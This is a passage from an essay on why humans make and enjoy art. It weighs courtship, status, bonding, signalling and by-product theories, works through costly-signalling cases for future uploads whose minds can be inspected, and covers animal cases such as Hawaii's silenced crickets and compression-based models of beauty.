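Modern Sweden and Britain are poor places to measure how art affected reproduction in the past. In *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success*, Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues (2025) studied two related peoples in Indonesian Papua, the Asmat and the Kamoro, who have high birth rates and a long tradition of woodcarving. Only men carve. Any man may learn, usually through a long apprenticeship, and carvers have high prestige. They interviewed 231 men, 101 of whom described themselves as carvers.

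The carvers had 4.45 children on average and the other men had 3.64. The carvers were also about two years older, and a simple adjustment for age reduced the difference to 0.62 children, which was still statistically significant. But men in these communities have children quickly when young, and the number levels off after about 40. When the researchers allowed for that curve, the difference was 0.52 children and no longer significant. It disappeared when they also adjusted for conscientiousness, coordination and creativity. They measured creativity by asking each man to name as many uses for a stone as he could in 30 seconds.

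Diligent, inventive men may become carvers and also raise more children, without the carving itself affecting how many they raise. Alternatively, carving might develop those qualities or show them off. If women choose carvers because a good carving reveals a diligent man, then comparing only equally diligent men removes the effect that Miller's theory predicts, so the vanishing difference is not a fair refutation of it. A survey taken at a single time cannot separate these explanations. The team also did not judge the quality of the carvings, so a master counted the same as a beginner.

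The study was also too small to detect the slight advantages that matter in evolution. Its estimate of 0.52 extra children is compatible with anything from no extra children to one. In the rat story, a 1% disadvantage was enough to make art rare. For these men, 1% would be 0.04 children, and detecting a difference that small would take a sample of tens of thousands of men.

Evidence from elsewhere is less favorable to the courtship account. Before the Papuan study, only one project had studied creativity in a society where couples do not deliberately limit births. Sorokowski and colleagues report that people in that society with more creative potential had fewer children, although the project measured general creativity and did not study artists.

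The claim that musical skill brings more sexual partners has fared worst in these tests. Ravignani reviewed four predictions about music and also found that the one about mating success failed. He found support for the other three, but most of them would hold for almost any theory in which evolution shaped music. A preference for mates who perform well is more specific to courtship, but the evidence for it comes from modern Western societies. No study has decisively tested whether artists have more children.

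### Taste for its own sake

A display can also spread through mate choice without advertising anything. *Love songs and serenades* notes that Darwin's original theory of sexual selection allowed the preferred traits to be completely arbitrary. In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher explained how an arbitrary preference could sustain itself.

Suppose some peahens happen to like long tails. Long-tailed males then get more mates, and their chicks tend to inherit both the father's genes for a long tail and the mother's genes for liking one. The taste therefore spreads along with the tails, and as more hens share it, long-tailed males gain a further advantage. Tails keep getting longer and the taste for them keeps growing until the tails become too great a burden. Biologists call this a runaway process, and it would work even if the long-tailed males were no healthier than the rest.

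The ornithologist Richard Prum argues in *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017) that much of the beauty in nature arose in this way, and he extends the idea to human art. Artists respond to what their audiences enjoy, and their works then change what audiences enjoy. Children can acquire these tastes without inheriting them through genes. For example, a pupil who learns to play the sitar will usually learn to love sitar music too.

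This account explains the variety of art well. A runaway process is extremely sensitive to its starting point, so two similar species in similar surroundings can end up with quite different displays. The same might be true of two villages. If one paints spirals and the other carves crocodiles, the difference would be hard to explain in terms of health or intelligence.

This flexibility is also a drawback, because a theory that permits any style rules out very little. Being choosy can also be a disadvantage. If a peahen spends an extra morning looking for the longest tail and her chicks are no healthier for it, a hen who mates with the first male she meets may do better. The preference should fade unless having attractive sons makes up for the time spent searching, or something else renews it. Ravignani also sees evidence against a purely aesthetic origin in the correlation between musical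 ability and other traits connected to fitness, which we would have no reason to expect if musical ability were an arbitrary ornament.

### Status

The economist Thorstein Veblen proposed in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that rich people waste money on purpose. An expensive pastime shows that they can afford it, and the prestige they gain encourages others to copy them. Straffon argues in *The Peacock Fallacy* (2021) that visual art works the same way, and that biologists who explained art by comparing it to the peacock's tail were reapplying to people an idea that had started in economics.

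Straffon disagrees with Miller about what art advertises. She thinks people mostly choose mates for direct benefits such as food, protection and social standing, and that there is little evidence they choose them for good genes. In foraging societies, for example, better hunters often father more children, but those children are not especially likely to survive. Women may therefore be choosing good hunters for their status and the food they bring. A study led by Helen Clegg found that success, measured as status, made visual artists attractive, whereas skill and creativity did not. Parents have arranged marriages in many societies, and have tended to care more about hard work and a good family than about the traits that are supposed to reveal good genes.

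If art brings status, it can benefit people in ways other than mating. Straffon suggests that visual art may have begun with personal ornaments that told others who the wearer was and which group they belonged to. A distant ally who recognised the wearer's beads might help in a bad season, and beads could also prevent a fight with strangers. This would explain why women make as much art as men and why children begin so early, which are both hard to explain if art is mainly a way for men to court women. The status account also fits the prestige of the Papuan carvers, and Sorokowski and colleagues suggest that art may help reproduction only in places where it raises a person's standing.

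However, a racehorse or a private island can show wealth as well as a painting can, so the need for status does not by itself explain why people make art. Straffon answers that a signal has to attract attention and be remembered, and that artists achieve this with pattern, contrast and exaggeration. That explains why a display should be striking, but striking things can be ugly. If rivals began to award status for the size of a bank balance, Veblen's theory would give them no reason to keep painting.

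### Singing in groups and to infants

The accounts so far concentrate on individual talent, yet much music involves people of ordinary ability singing together. Patrick Savage and colleagues (2021), in *Music as a Coevolved System for Social Bonding*, argue that music's main purpose is social bonding. A steady beat lets dozens of people predict one another's movements, and moving together is enjoyable and makes them feel closer. Apes bond by grooming, which works with only one or two partners at a time, whereas a whole group can share a song. On this view, culture and genes evolved together, because once groups had musical customs, people who took readily to music gained more from them.

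In experiments, people who sing or move in time with one another often feel closer or cooperate better afterwards, which gives the account some support. Sorokowski and colleagues consider the evidence for a social function to be stronger for music and dance than for the other arts. But a present effect does not show why the ability evolved. If loyalty to the group helped people survive, selection could have made them more loyal without music or dance. The account also has a free-rider problem, since someone who skipped the dance would still enjoy the group's protection.

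Samuel Mehr and colleagues argue in *Origins of Music in Credible Signaling* (2021) that music evolved to send a message to others rather than to bond a group. Suppose two bands of warriors meet and one performs an intricate dance in perfect time. Its members must have practised together for many hours, which a hastily assembled crowd could not have done. The other band can infer that the dancers would also fight well together, and may decide to ally with them or leave them alone. Each performer then gains from belonging to a group that others respect.

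The same authors propose a second origin for songs to infants. A baby depends on adults whose attention it shares with siblings and everything else, and it cannot easily tell whether a parent holding it is also attending to it. Singing to a baby takes some attention and is hard to do while talking to someone else, so a lullaby is good evidence that the singer is attending to the child.

Listeners can often tell a lullaby from a dance song even when both come from unfamiliar societies. This supports the idea, since it suggests that songs have recognisable forms that suit particular uses. But slow, soft sounds might calm infants for reasons unrelated to signalling, and parents everywhere could have discovered that by trial and error. Neither theory explains much about a landscape painting or a poem that someone reads alone.

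### Practice for the mind

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2001), in *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?*, note that people enjoy art even when it changes nothing in the world around them, and suggest that the useful changes take place in the brain. A young animal that plays at chasing and fleeing is practising for real danger. In the same way, a story can let a child think through a betrayal without losing a friend, and drawing trains the hand and eye. Such practice brings no immediate benefit, so on their account people would neglect it if beauty gave them no pleasure.

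This explanation covers audiences as well as artists, and the early age at which art begins supports it. Children as young as two make up songs and draw, more than a decade before they could use a courtship display.

The idea that art is practice for other skills is difficult to test, because children who draw a lot may have had steady hands to begin with. The Papuan carvers scored higher than other men on creativity and conscientiousness. Carving may have trained these traits, or careless men may have given up carving, as Sorokowski and colleagues noticed on their visits. For the idea to hold, art must also be better practice than the alternatives. A young hunter may learn more from an hour of tracking animals than from an hour of hearing about them. It is also unclear what a grandmother is practising for when she listens to a song she has heard many times before.

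### Cheesecake

Steven Pinker, in *How the Mind Works* (1997), compared music to cheesecake. People enjoy cheesecake because humans evolved a liking for the sugar in ripe fruit and the fat in nuts and meat, which were valuable and often scarce, and cooks later found a way to supply both in large amounts. Pinker suspects that music likewise stimulates several abilities at once, such as hearing speech, picking out sounds in a noisy place and responding to emotional cries, and that it does so intensely without serving their original purposes. He explains much of the other arts in a similar way, partly by the pursuit of status, though he allows that fiction may teach people something about life.

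Genetic evidence is compatible with this. According to Ravignani, most genes that researchers have linked to processing music are equally linked to processing speech sounds. Nobody can tell whether these shared genes became common because of speech, music or both.

He also describes an experiment that shows how musical features can emerge without any new genes. A Scottish undergraduate with no musical training tried to copy random drumming patterns. The next student copied the first student's attempt, and so on down a chain. The patterns became more regular and came to share features with rhythms from most of the world's musical traditions, even though nobody was choosing a mate, strengthening a friendship or trying to gain status. Some patterns are easier to hear, remember and repeat, so they survive copying.

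Pinker's view faces Grosse's objection that selection should have removed such a waste long ago. One answer is that selection could not remove it without damaging something useful. Suppose a good ear for speech raises a person's reproductive success by 5% and the singing that comes with it lowers it by 1%. The combination still raises reproductive success by about 4%, so it spreads. A person with the good ear but no urge to sing would do better still, but if the same genes produce both, such a person may never be born.

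Descendants might not face the same restriction. An engineer who can edit an upload, or design a mind from scratch, could perhaps keep the good ear and leave out the singing. A by-product that survived in humans because evolution could not separate it from something useful could then disappear quickly.

A by-product can also become useful later. Sorokowski and colleagues give the example of feathers, which first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. Singing could have begun as a side effect of speech and then become a way to soothe infants or impress neighbours. If so, how art began may explain little about why it has lasted.

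### Several arts, and the difference between making and enjoying

These accounts can be compatible, although they are often presented as competitors. A lullaby may show a parent's attention, a war dance may show the strength of an alliance, and a novel may do neither. *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited* describes courtship, social cohesion and care for infants as compatible explanations of music. A single object can also serve several purposes. Asmat and Kamoro carvings are used in initiation rites, bring their makers prestige and sometimes earn money from visitors. Ravignani suggests that the parts of musical ability, such as keeping a beat and preferring certain intervals, may have evolved separately. Competition could therefore remove some kinds of art, such as love songs, and leave others, such as lullabies.

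An explanation of why people make art may not explain why they enjoy it. Miller's theory requires an audience that notices skill, and such an audience would presumably enjoy skilful work, but the theory explains much less about the pleasure of a sunset. Veblen's theory could work even if people took no aesthetic pleasure in art, as long as the expense impressed them. The cheesecake comparison is better at explaining why sounds and pictures please people. On this account, people make them because they want that pleasure, or the money that others will pay for it.

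*Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues, 2025) estimates from data on 9,169 Swedish twins that genes account for up to 54% of the differences in how rewarding people find music. These genes were partly different from those that affect how accurately people perceive music. The study did not compare enjoying music with making it, but its result shows that a population could in principle lose its enjoyment of music while still perceiving it accurately, or the reverse.

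Whether descendants keep art depends largely on which of the conditions that once supported it still hold. Uploads that reproduce by copying themselves would not need to court mates, but they might still need allies. The table lists the conditions that follow from each account. Under the by-product account, art never gives a net advantage in selection, so that row lists the conditions under which it would persist or disappear.

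| Account | Art keeps paying its way if | Art stops paying its way if |
|---|---|---|
| Courtship display of fitness (Miller) | Agents need mates in order to reproduce, and judge them partly by their art | They reproduce by copying, or can judge a mate's qualities more cheaply |
| Taste and ornament evolving together (Darwin, Fisher, Prum) | Audiences' tastes decide which artists leave offspring or pupils, and choosing costs little | Choosing costs more than it brings, or success no longer depends on pleasing an audience |
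| Status display (Veblen, Straffon) | Prestige brings allies, mates or resources, and people award it for art | People award prestige for something else, or prestige no longer brings anything useful |
| Social bonding (Savage and colleagues) | Groups need trust, and music creates it more cheaply than the alternatives | Contracts, monitoring or built-in loyalty create trust more cheaply |
| Signal of coalition strength (Mehr and colleagues) | Outsiders cannot check an alliance directly, and a good performance takes long practice together | Outsiders can check it directly, or anyone can perform well without practice |
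| Signal of parental attention (Mehr and colleagues) | The young depend on carers and cannot easily tell whether those carers are attending to them | New agents start life as adults, or can check a carer's attention in another way |
| Practice for the mind (Tooby and Cosmides) | Minds learn from experience, and art is a cheap and safe way to train them | Minds receive their skills ready-made, or other training works better |
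| By-product (Pinker) | Useful traits cannot exist without bringing art along (art persists at a cost) | Selection or a designer can keep the useful traits and drop the art |

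## Whether costly display survives when minds can be inspected

On several of these accounts, people make art partly to show others something about themselves, such as health, wealth or loyalty. If so, art's future depends on whether later agents still need to prove such things and whether they find a way to do it that takes fewer resources.

### A worked case

Suppose that some agents are able and others less able, that nobody can tell them apart by looking, and that being recognised as able brings better partners and better work, worth 10 units of practice. Any agent can put on a display, such as a difficult piece of music, and choose how ambitious to make it. A display of size x takes an able agent x units of practice and a less able agent 3x.

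A less able agent who imitates the display gains 10 and loses 3x, so imitation is worthwhile only if x is below 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3. Able agents can therefore identify themselves with a display just above that size. They lose about 3.3 and gain 10, for a net gain of about 6.7, while the less able do better not to display. The arrangement is stable because nobody gains by departing from it alone. For example, an able agent who skipped the display would save 3.3 but miss out on the 10.

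Able agents might still prefer a world without display. If nine agents in ten are able and nobody displays, partners who expect the average will value a stranger at 9, which is more than the 6.7 an able agent is left with after displaying. But then any able agent could gain a little from a small display. As more of them displayed, partners would think less of those who did not, until every able agent had to give up the full 3.3.

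The display works only because faking it takes more resources than performing it honestly. If both took the same amount, able agents would have to spend the whole 10 to deter imitators, and would gain nothing. Uploads might face this problem. Bostrom imagines them hiring mental modules for arithmetic or language from specialist firms. If anyone could hire the same violin module at the same price, listeners would learn nothing about a player from good playing. Exact copying would also leave fewer strangers to assess. An employer who has worked with one upload for a year knows a great deal about its thousand newest copies, so they don't need to audition.

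Suppose that an auditor can examine a mind directly and certify its ability for a fee of 1. An able agent who buys a certificate ends up 9 ahead instead of 6.7, so once partners accept certificates, able agents stop displaying. But suppose the audit misses a quality that partners care about, worth 2 of the 10, and that agents without this quality would again pay three times as much to imitate a display of it. Because they could gain only 2 by imitating, a display of about 0.7, one-fifth of the original, is enough to deter them. The audit and the small display together cost 1.7, about half of what display alone cost before. If the auditor raised the fee above about 2.7, able agents would go back to the full display.

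### Whether honest signals must be wasteful

The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi thought that waste made signals honest. He proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a handicap that tests its owner, so a male that has survived with a long one must be strong. He later argued that wasting resources is convincing because only those with plenty can spare them. If he was right, thrifty descendants could not keep art as a signal, because art made without waste would not be convincing.

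In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) describe how this idea was ridiculed before it entered the textbooks. Richard Dawkins objected that if handicaps were attractive as such, selection should produce males with one leg and one eye. Three early mathematical models also failed to support Zahavi. In the first, females who chose handicapped males were at a disadvantage because their offspring inherited the handicap. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which better males display more because extra display harms them less, and concluded that Zahavi had been right. Dawkins changed his mind, and John Maynard Smith, another leading critic, publicly apologised to Zahavi.

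Penn and Számadó think that the critics conceded too readily. Grafen's model needs extra display to cost a weak male more than a strong one, but this doesn't imply that display is wasteful. Honest males in the model had to pay a positive cost only because of a separate assumption about the weakest males. The economist Michael Spence had already used nearly the same model to explain why employers value degrees. Even if a course teaches nothing useful, a degree can identify able applicants as long as less able students find it more costly to get.

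On this view, signals stay honest because cheating would be costly. In the worked case, imitation would cost 10, which deters imitators even though nobody ever incurs that cost. The cost to honest agents can be tiny. If imitation cost a hundred times as much as honest performance, an honest display costing 0.1 would be enough. In a model by Magnus Enquist, rivals for food or territory can use signals that cost nothing. A weak animal that pretends to be strong will scare off other weak ones but will sometimes have to fight a strong one, and if those fights are damaging enough, bluffing does the animal more harm than good. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) likewise attributes honesty to what cheating would cost.

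Signals can also be useful without being fully honest. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a game in which one player may ask another for help. Partly honest signalling evolved far more often than handicap signalling, though both were possible. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, offer an explanation of large ornaments that doesn't require waste. In their model, animals divide their effort between staying alive and attracting mates, and selection acts against those that put too much into either. An animal in good condition can put more effort into both, so it tends to have the larger ornament.

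The critics seem right about the logic, and their view is partly good news for art. A jazz pianist can improvise in a few minutes something a beginner could not produce after a year of practice. The performance is convincing even though it takes the pianist little effort, so a rival who never plays saves little effort. But if selection favours efficient signals, able agents will look for the smallest display that works, which is unlikely to be as elaborate as a symphony.

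Audiences may also dislike waste when they share its cost. Penn and Számadó describe a model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which males advertise their quality to females, and honest signalling is stable only when the females do not bear the cost of the advertising. An upload looking for a business partner would bear some of that cost, because whatever the partner had spent on display would not be available to the firm.

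### What an inspector could learn

Professional lenders today rely more on bank statements and ownership certificates than on designer suits and Rolex watches. Bostrom suggests that auditing firms might one day inspect other qualities just as directly. Faking a result would still take a lot of resources, but honest agents would need far fewer than they now use for showy display. Both Spence and Grafen accepted that nobody needs to signal a quality that others can already see, so complete inspection would remove the need for signaling.

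Wealth, however, is among the easiest qualities to audit, and people still buy luxury watches to display it. Miller's *Waste is good* (Prospect, 1999) compares headphones that cost £9,652 with a £25 pair that sounded almost as good to most ears. Buyers of the expensive pair could presumably have proved their wealth with a bank statement, but the people they were trying to impress would never ask for one and might have thought less of anyone who offered it.

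Ability is harder to read from a scan. An inspector with a complete map of a composer's brain could not tell from the map alone whether her next quartet will be any good. The inspector could run a copy of her and ask it to write a quartet, but that test would itself produce music, even if only the inspector heard it. Testing for taste or invention may therefore require somebody to make something. This would preserve some art as long as partners wanted those qualities for some further purpose, though the inspector could delete the work after the test.

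Future conduct is even harder to establish by inspection, because minds change as they learn. An audit that found a mind trustworthy might be out of date within months. Displays also go out of date, so they would have the advantage only if repeating them took fewer resources than repeating the audit.

Inspecting minds might make loyalty easier to check than it is now. If a scan could confirm the permanent commitments that Bostrom imagines, a war dance would add nothing. If it couldn't, partners might look for evidence that takes a long time to build up. Ten years of weekly rehearsals, for example, give each member of a quartet something to lose by leaving. But running a shop together for ten years does the same, so this kind of evidence doesn't require music.

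Agents could also refuse inspection, but this may not help them much. Suppose ten agents have abilities worth 1 to 10, inspection is free, and partners value anyone who refuses at the average of all who refuse. If all ten refuse, partners value each at 5.5, so the five best agents ask for inspection. The average of the rest drops to 3, so the next two come forward, and so on until only the worst agent, who has nothing to gain from inspection, still refuses.

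But an inspector who can read a mind can also steal from it, so uploads might refuse inspection to protect trade secrets, bargaining plans or the skills they earn a living from. Partners could not then assume that those who refuse have something shameful to hide. In the worked case, an agent who expected an audit to expose secrets worth 3 would expect to lose 4 in total from it, and the display, at 3.3, would again be the smaller loss.

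Partners also have to trust the auditor. A less able agent would pay almost 10 for a false certificate, so an auditor must stand to lose more than that by selling one. If four partners each insisted on their own auditor, an agent would pay 4 in fees, whereas all four could attend the same concert.

Some display would therefore probably survive inspection, as in the version of the worked case where display shrank to 0.7, but it need not be art. Agents could show their ability by playing chess or proving theorems. They could show wealth by destroying property, as chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, did at ceremonies called potlatches. To survive, art would have to be at least as good a test as these alternatives, or please its audience in a way that they don't.

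### Display without mates

Bostrom's other reason for doubt is that many of nature's showiest displays exist to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Miller once made a similar point about work. Many people make luxuries that others buy to show off, and he suggested that if an asexual species invented automation, most of its members would lose their jobs for good.

Animals that no longer reproduce sexually provide a partial test. *Timema*, a genus of American stick insects, has 17 sexual species and four that appear to be asexual, according to *Sexual conflict as a constraint on asexual reproduction*. Asexual females lay eggs that develop without fertilization, so they gain nothing by attracting males. *Sex-biased gene expression is repeatedly masculinized in asexual females* reports that they produce less of the scents that attract males and have a smaller organ for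 storing sperm.

These traits could have decayed because mutations slowly damaged them once they no longer mattered, or because females who put less energy into them left more offspring. Tanja Schwander and her colleagues studied the question in 2013. If mutations were responsible, the oldest asexual lineages should have lost the most. *Repeated Evolution of Asexuality Involves Convergent Gene Expression Changes* notes that very young lineages have lost as much as old ones, which suggests that selection was responsible.

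A review of 93 asexual animal lineages found that sexual traits tend to decay, especially those used to find and attract mates, but there are exceptions. *Parthenogenetic Females of the Stick Insect Clitarchus hookeri Maintain Sexual Traits* describes both the review and one exception, a stick insect with sexual and asexual populations. Two other stick insects, *Bacillus atticus* and *Bacillus rossius*, also keep working sexual traits without sex.

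Audiences can also lose their discrimination, because a taste that evolved for choosing mates may fade once there is no choice to make. *Evidence for stronger discrimination between conspecific and heterospecific mating partners* reports that, in a freshwater snail, sexual females distinguished more sharply between males of their own species and those of another than asexual females did.

Giving up sex removes the need to impress mates, but other audiences remain. Gazelles leap high into the air in front of predators, perhaps to show that they would be hard to catch, and red deer stags roar at rival stags. Bostrom quotes an anthropological example that counts against his own conclusion. Nation states don't mate, yet they compete for prestige by building vast road systems and landing people on the Moon. The example is not conclusive, because states consist of people with inherited appetites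 for status, but a state can use prestige to win allies and discourage enemies whatever its citizens' motives are.

Agents that don't mate can still compete for status, as long as status brings them something they need. For uploads, that might be money to pay for more copies. If customers decide which uploads to hire, and hired uploads can afford to copy themselves, then customers influence uploads as peahens influence peacocks. If customers preferred workers who sang well, singing would spread through the population. But customers could keep that preference only if they could afford it.

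### A rich and peaceful island

In a video essay, Tim Tyler suggests that sexual selection could become stronger in future. He argues that mate choice has most influence where natural selection is weak, as it often is on remote islands without predators. Mate preferences can then push a trait to extremes, because no predator catches the males who have the most exaggerated forms of it. Tyler describes humanity as living on a kind of island in space, with plenty of resources, no predators in sight, and laws against men fighting each other. He compares the large human brain to the plumage of birds of paradise, and takes today's vast spending on games and pornography as a sign that people are following the same path.

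The Bengalese finch shows that a display can become more elaborate in safety. It is the domestic form of the white-rumped munia (*Lonchura striata*), and Japanese breeders have kept it for about 250 years, selecting birds for their plumage and for how well they raise chicks, but not for their singing. Wild munias sing their notes in nearly the same order each time, while Bengalese finches vary the order much more.

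The biologist Kazuo Okanoya, who has studied the finches for decades, thinks captivity lifted several restrictions on their song. A wild male has to sound like his own species, avoid attracting predators and find his own food, and a caged one does not. Females also respond more strongly to complex songs, but their preference may have mattered less in cages, where breeders decided much of the pairing. The complexity may also have been a side effect of breeders selecting for some other trait they liked.

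Tyler's island and Bostrom's future of bare subsistence are less contradictory than they look. The finches stayed comfortable because their keepers fed them and controlled their numbers. Uploads who could copy themselves freely would use up their spare resources, perhaps within weeks, leaving little time for display to flourish. Tyler's prediction would be more plausible if something limited their numbers and they still chose one another as mates, partners or employees. His essay is a warning, though, because he argues that the longer a species spends growing ornaments, the worse its chances when predators arrive, as one did in Hawaii.

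### The silenced crickets

Male Pacific field crickets (*Teleogryllus oceanicus*) attract females with a song they make by rubbing their wings together. In Hawaii, the song also attracts *Ormia ochracea*, a parasitic fly from North America that was first recorded there in 1989. The female fly leaves larvae on the singer, and they burrow into him, eat him from the inside and come out about ten days later.

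The biologist Marlene Zuk saw the result on the island of Kauai. In the 1990s the fly infested a third of the crickets, as Susan Milius reported in Science News, and in 2001 Zuk heard a single male calling. In 2003 she heard none, but her headlamp showed more crickets than there had been for years. *Silent night* (Zuk, Rotenberry and Tinghitella, 2006) documented that more than 90% of the males had become silent, with flat wings that lacked the structures that make the sound. *Field cricket genome reveals the footprint of recent, abrupt adaptation* reported that the change took fewer than 20 generations, at three or four generations a year. The later study *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* put the silent share of the Kauai population at 100%.

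Song still attracted females, but it had become too dangerous. In *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets*, Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) measured the danger by playing recorded song in 489 ten-minute trials at 11 sites on three islands. The recordings attracted 415 flies, while the same number of silent traps attracted one.

From such counts they estimated that a silent male is about 2.08 times as successful as a singer at escaping the fly, but an earlier study had found him only 0.61 times as successful at attracting mates. Multiplying the two gives a net figure of about 1.27, which means that singers have a disadvantage of roughly 21%, compared with 1% in the slow version of the rat story. These approximations rest on assumptions about cricket lifespans and fly larvae. The net figure also varied between sites, from 0.61 to 2.26. The lowest figure came from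 a site on Kauai where singing was relatively safe, with 36 trials attracting a single fly, and many males there still sing.

Hearing song prompts crickets of both sexes to put more into reproduction. Genetic evidence suggests that the breeding population shrank after the fly arrived, and Rayner and colleagues think the scarcity of song could have made the decline worse, even though silence protected each male that inherited it.

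Males with new songs have since appeared in Hawaii. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* (Welsh, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) lists at least four types, called purring, rattling, curlywing and smallwing, all quieter than the original singers. In field tests, 46.6% of Hawaiian females walked towards a recording of the rattling song, compared with 5.4% of females in Australia, where the fly is absent. Hawaiian females may have become less choosy because suitable males are hard to find.

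The new songs are much quieter than the original, and it is uncertain how fully they replace it. Welsh and colleagues estimate that a female can hear the original song from 24.4 metres away, rattling from about half a metre and purring from less than ten centimetres. These estimates are based on the hearing of Australian and Polynesian crickets and are calculated for one pitch at a time, and some Hawaiian females have responded to purring from a metre away. Rayner and colleagues group curlywing and smallwing males with the silenced ones because their song is barely louder than the background noise.

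### How far the animal cases carry over

Loss of display is common among animals. In *Widespread Loss of Sexually Selected Traits* (2001), John Wiens reviewed evolutionary family trees and found that many lineages had lost showy male traits that their ancestors had. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* distinguishes relaxed selection, where a trait no longer helps but does no harm, from reversed selection, where having it is a disadvantage. Useless traits tend to disappear quickly when they are a disadvantage, but can persist for a very long time when they do little harm. Many silent crickets, for example, still rub their useless wings together as if they were singing.

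Some human art, like humming while working, takes almost no resources, while building a cathedral can occupy a town for generations. If art lost its value as a signal in a society with a surplus, humming might continue indefinitely, but cathedral building would be at more risk. At bare subsistence, even the small amount of energy used in humming could put an agent at a disadvantage.

Planning would speed up these losses, but it could also make them easier to reverse. Crickets had to wait for a mutation, whereas a firm that expects hard times can dismiss its orchestra in an afternoon and hire the players back later. Asexual stick insects may be unable to return to sex once they have lost the ability to attract males and fertilise eggs, but people can revive a style of music from a score if anyone still wants to hear it.

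Minds that plan could also deal with the danger and keep the song. Unlike the crickets, people threatened by such a fly could agree to exterminate it or to make music only where it was absent. They could also play so quietly that only friends heard them. Competition is harder to exclude than a fly, because the danger comes from other agents who devote fewer resources to music.

The largest difference between human art and animal display may be in motive. People sing for pleasure when no one is listening and, as far as anyone knows, crickets do not. Someone who loves playing the piano has a reason to continue after it stops impressing anyone. Playing would still take time and effort, but if art stopped working as a signal, only one of the reasons for making it would disappear.

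Listeners may change more slowly than performers. After about twenty years in which song had become rare at many sites, Hawaiian female crickets still preferred the original song to the new ones, and in the field they walked towards it more readily than Australian females did. The fly had selected against singing in males but not against the females' preference for song.

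## Whether any learning mind would find things beautiful

If it did little harm, human enjoyment of beauty could outlast its uses, as the female crickets' taste for song has so far. It would be more likely to survive if it came with an ability that every successful mind needs. Pinker links it to abilities such as a good ear for speech, which an upload might replace. Other theorists link it to learning, and a mind that gave up learning would soon fall behind its rivals.

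### Cost and separability

Suppose appreciation is a by-product of a useful ability. Let c be the growth a mind gives up by having appreciation, mostly through time spent on beautiful things. Let d be the growth it would lose if losing appreciation also damaged the ability. A mind without appreciation then grows faster by c − d. Selection removes appreciation if c is larger than d, provided that minds without it arise and their descendants also lack it.

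If the disadvantage c is tiny, selection may never remove the trait. In a population of 10,000, chance affects a trait's survival more than a disadvantage much smaller than 1 in 10,000 does, so a tendency to feel brief pleasure at a tidy proof could persist indefinitely even if nothing useful depended on it.

Suppose an upload has sixteen working hours a day and spends one of them listening to music, which reduces her output by about 6%. If losing all pleasure in patterns would slow her learning and reduce her output by 10%, a copy who worked all sixteen hours without that pleasure would do worse than she does. But a third upload who took just as much pleasure in patterns, and found them all in her work, would avoid both losses and outcompete the other two. So even if beauty is tied to learning, competition could preserve appreciation without preserving art.

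### Saving bits

*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a mind that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it all. This is useful because a shorter description usually depends on a regularity that also helps with prediction. Newton's law of gravity, for example, fits on one line and shortens the description of every falling apple.

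On this theory, the fewer bits an observer needs to describe something, the more beautiful she finds it. A face close to the average of those she has seen takes few extra bits, so it looks beautiful to her, and mathematicians like short proofs for the same reason. But a beautiful thing can be dull. Schmidhuber defines interestingness as the rate at which beauty grows while the observer learns:

I = dB/dt

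Here B is the thing's beauty to that observer. The reward depends on this growth. If C(p, h) is the number of bits that a method of description p needs for the observer's whole history h, then finding a better method earns

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both methods have to describe the same history, so the observer gains nothing just by looking at something easy.

Suppose a tune has 64 notes, each one of eight pitches. Each note takes three bits to record, so a listener who hears no pattern needs 192 bits. She then notices that the second half repeats the first. Now she needs 96 bits for the first half and, say, 10 for the instruction to repeat it, which saves 86 bits. Later she notices that the second quarter is the first quarter upside down. That brings the total to 48 + 10 + 10 = 68 bits and saves another 38. The tune is now more beautiful to her than ever, but it will bore her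 if it has no more patterns to find.

An observer finds a dark room boring because she can already describe it in almost no bits, and random static boring because she will never find a shorter description of it. Schmidhuber's first curious program, in 1990, earned reward for its prediction errors, which would have kept it watching static. He corrected this the following year by rewarding improvement in its predictions instead.

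The theory leaves out much of what people love in art. Schmidhuber excludes the pleasure of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. A single note repeated 64 times would take fewer bits to encode than any melody, so it ought to be the most beautiful tune. He avoids this by comparing only patterns that the observer regards as comparable, but he gives no general rule for deciding which patterns are comparable. Much of his evidence is informal, such as the grin he saw in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling. He suggests experiments to check whether people's pleasure peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

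### Ease now and ease later

People also enjoy things they already know well, which a reward for improvement alone does not explain. Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, allow for both kinds of pleasure. An early version, *Introducing a computational model of aesthetic value* (2021), sets out the two parts. The first is how easily the mind processes what it is perceiving now. The second is how much the experience improves its processing of what it expects to perceive later. With equal weight on each part,

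A = r + ΔV

Here r is the log probability that the mind's current model of the world assigns to what it perceives. V is the average r the mind can expect in future, and it falls as the model becomes a worse match for the things the mind is likely to meet. ΔV is the change in V that the experience causes.

Suppose a scale of harmony puts folk songs at 0 and modern jazz at 4. A listener who grew up with folk songs has moved to a city where she expects to hear jazz. Her model is a bell curve centred on m with a standard deviation of 1, and the music she expects has the same spread. Leaving out constants, a piece at x gives r = −(x − m)²/2, and V = −(4 − m)²/2. Each piece moves m halfway towards x.

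| Piece | Ease now (r) | Her new m | Gain in future ease (ΔV) | Aesthetic value (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk song, at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jazzy folk song, at 2 | −2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Modern jazz, at 4 | −8 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

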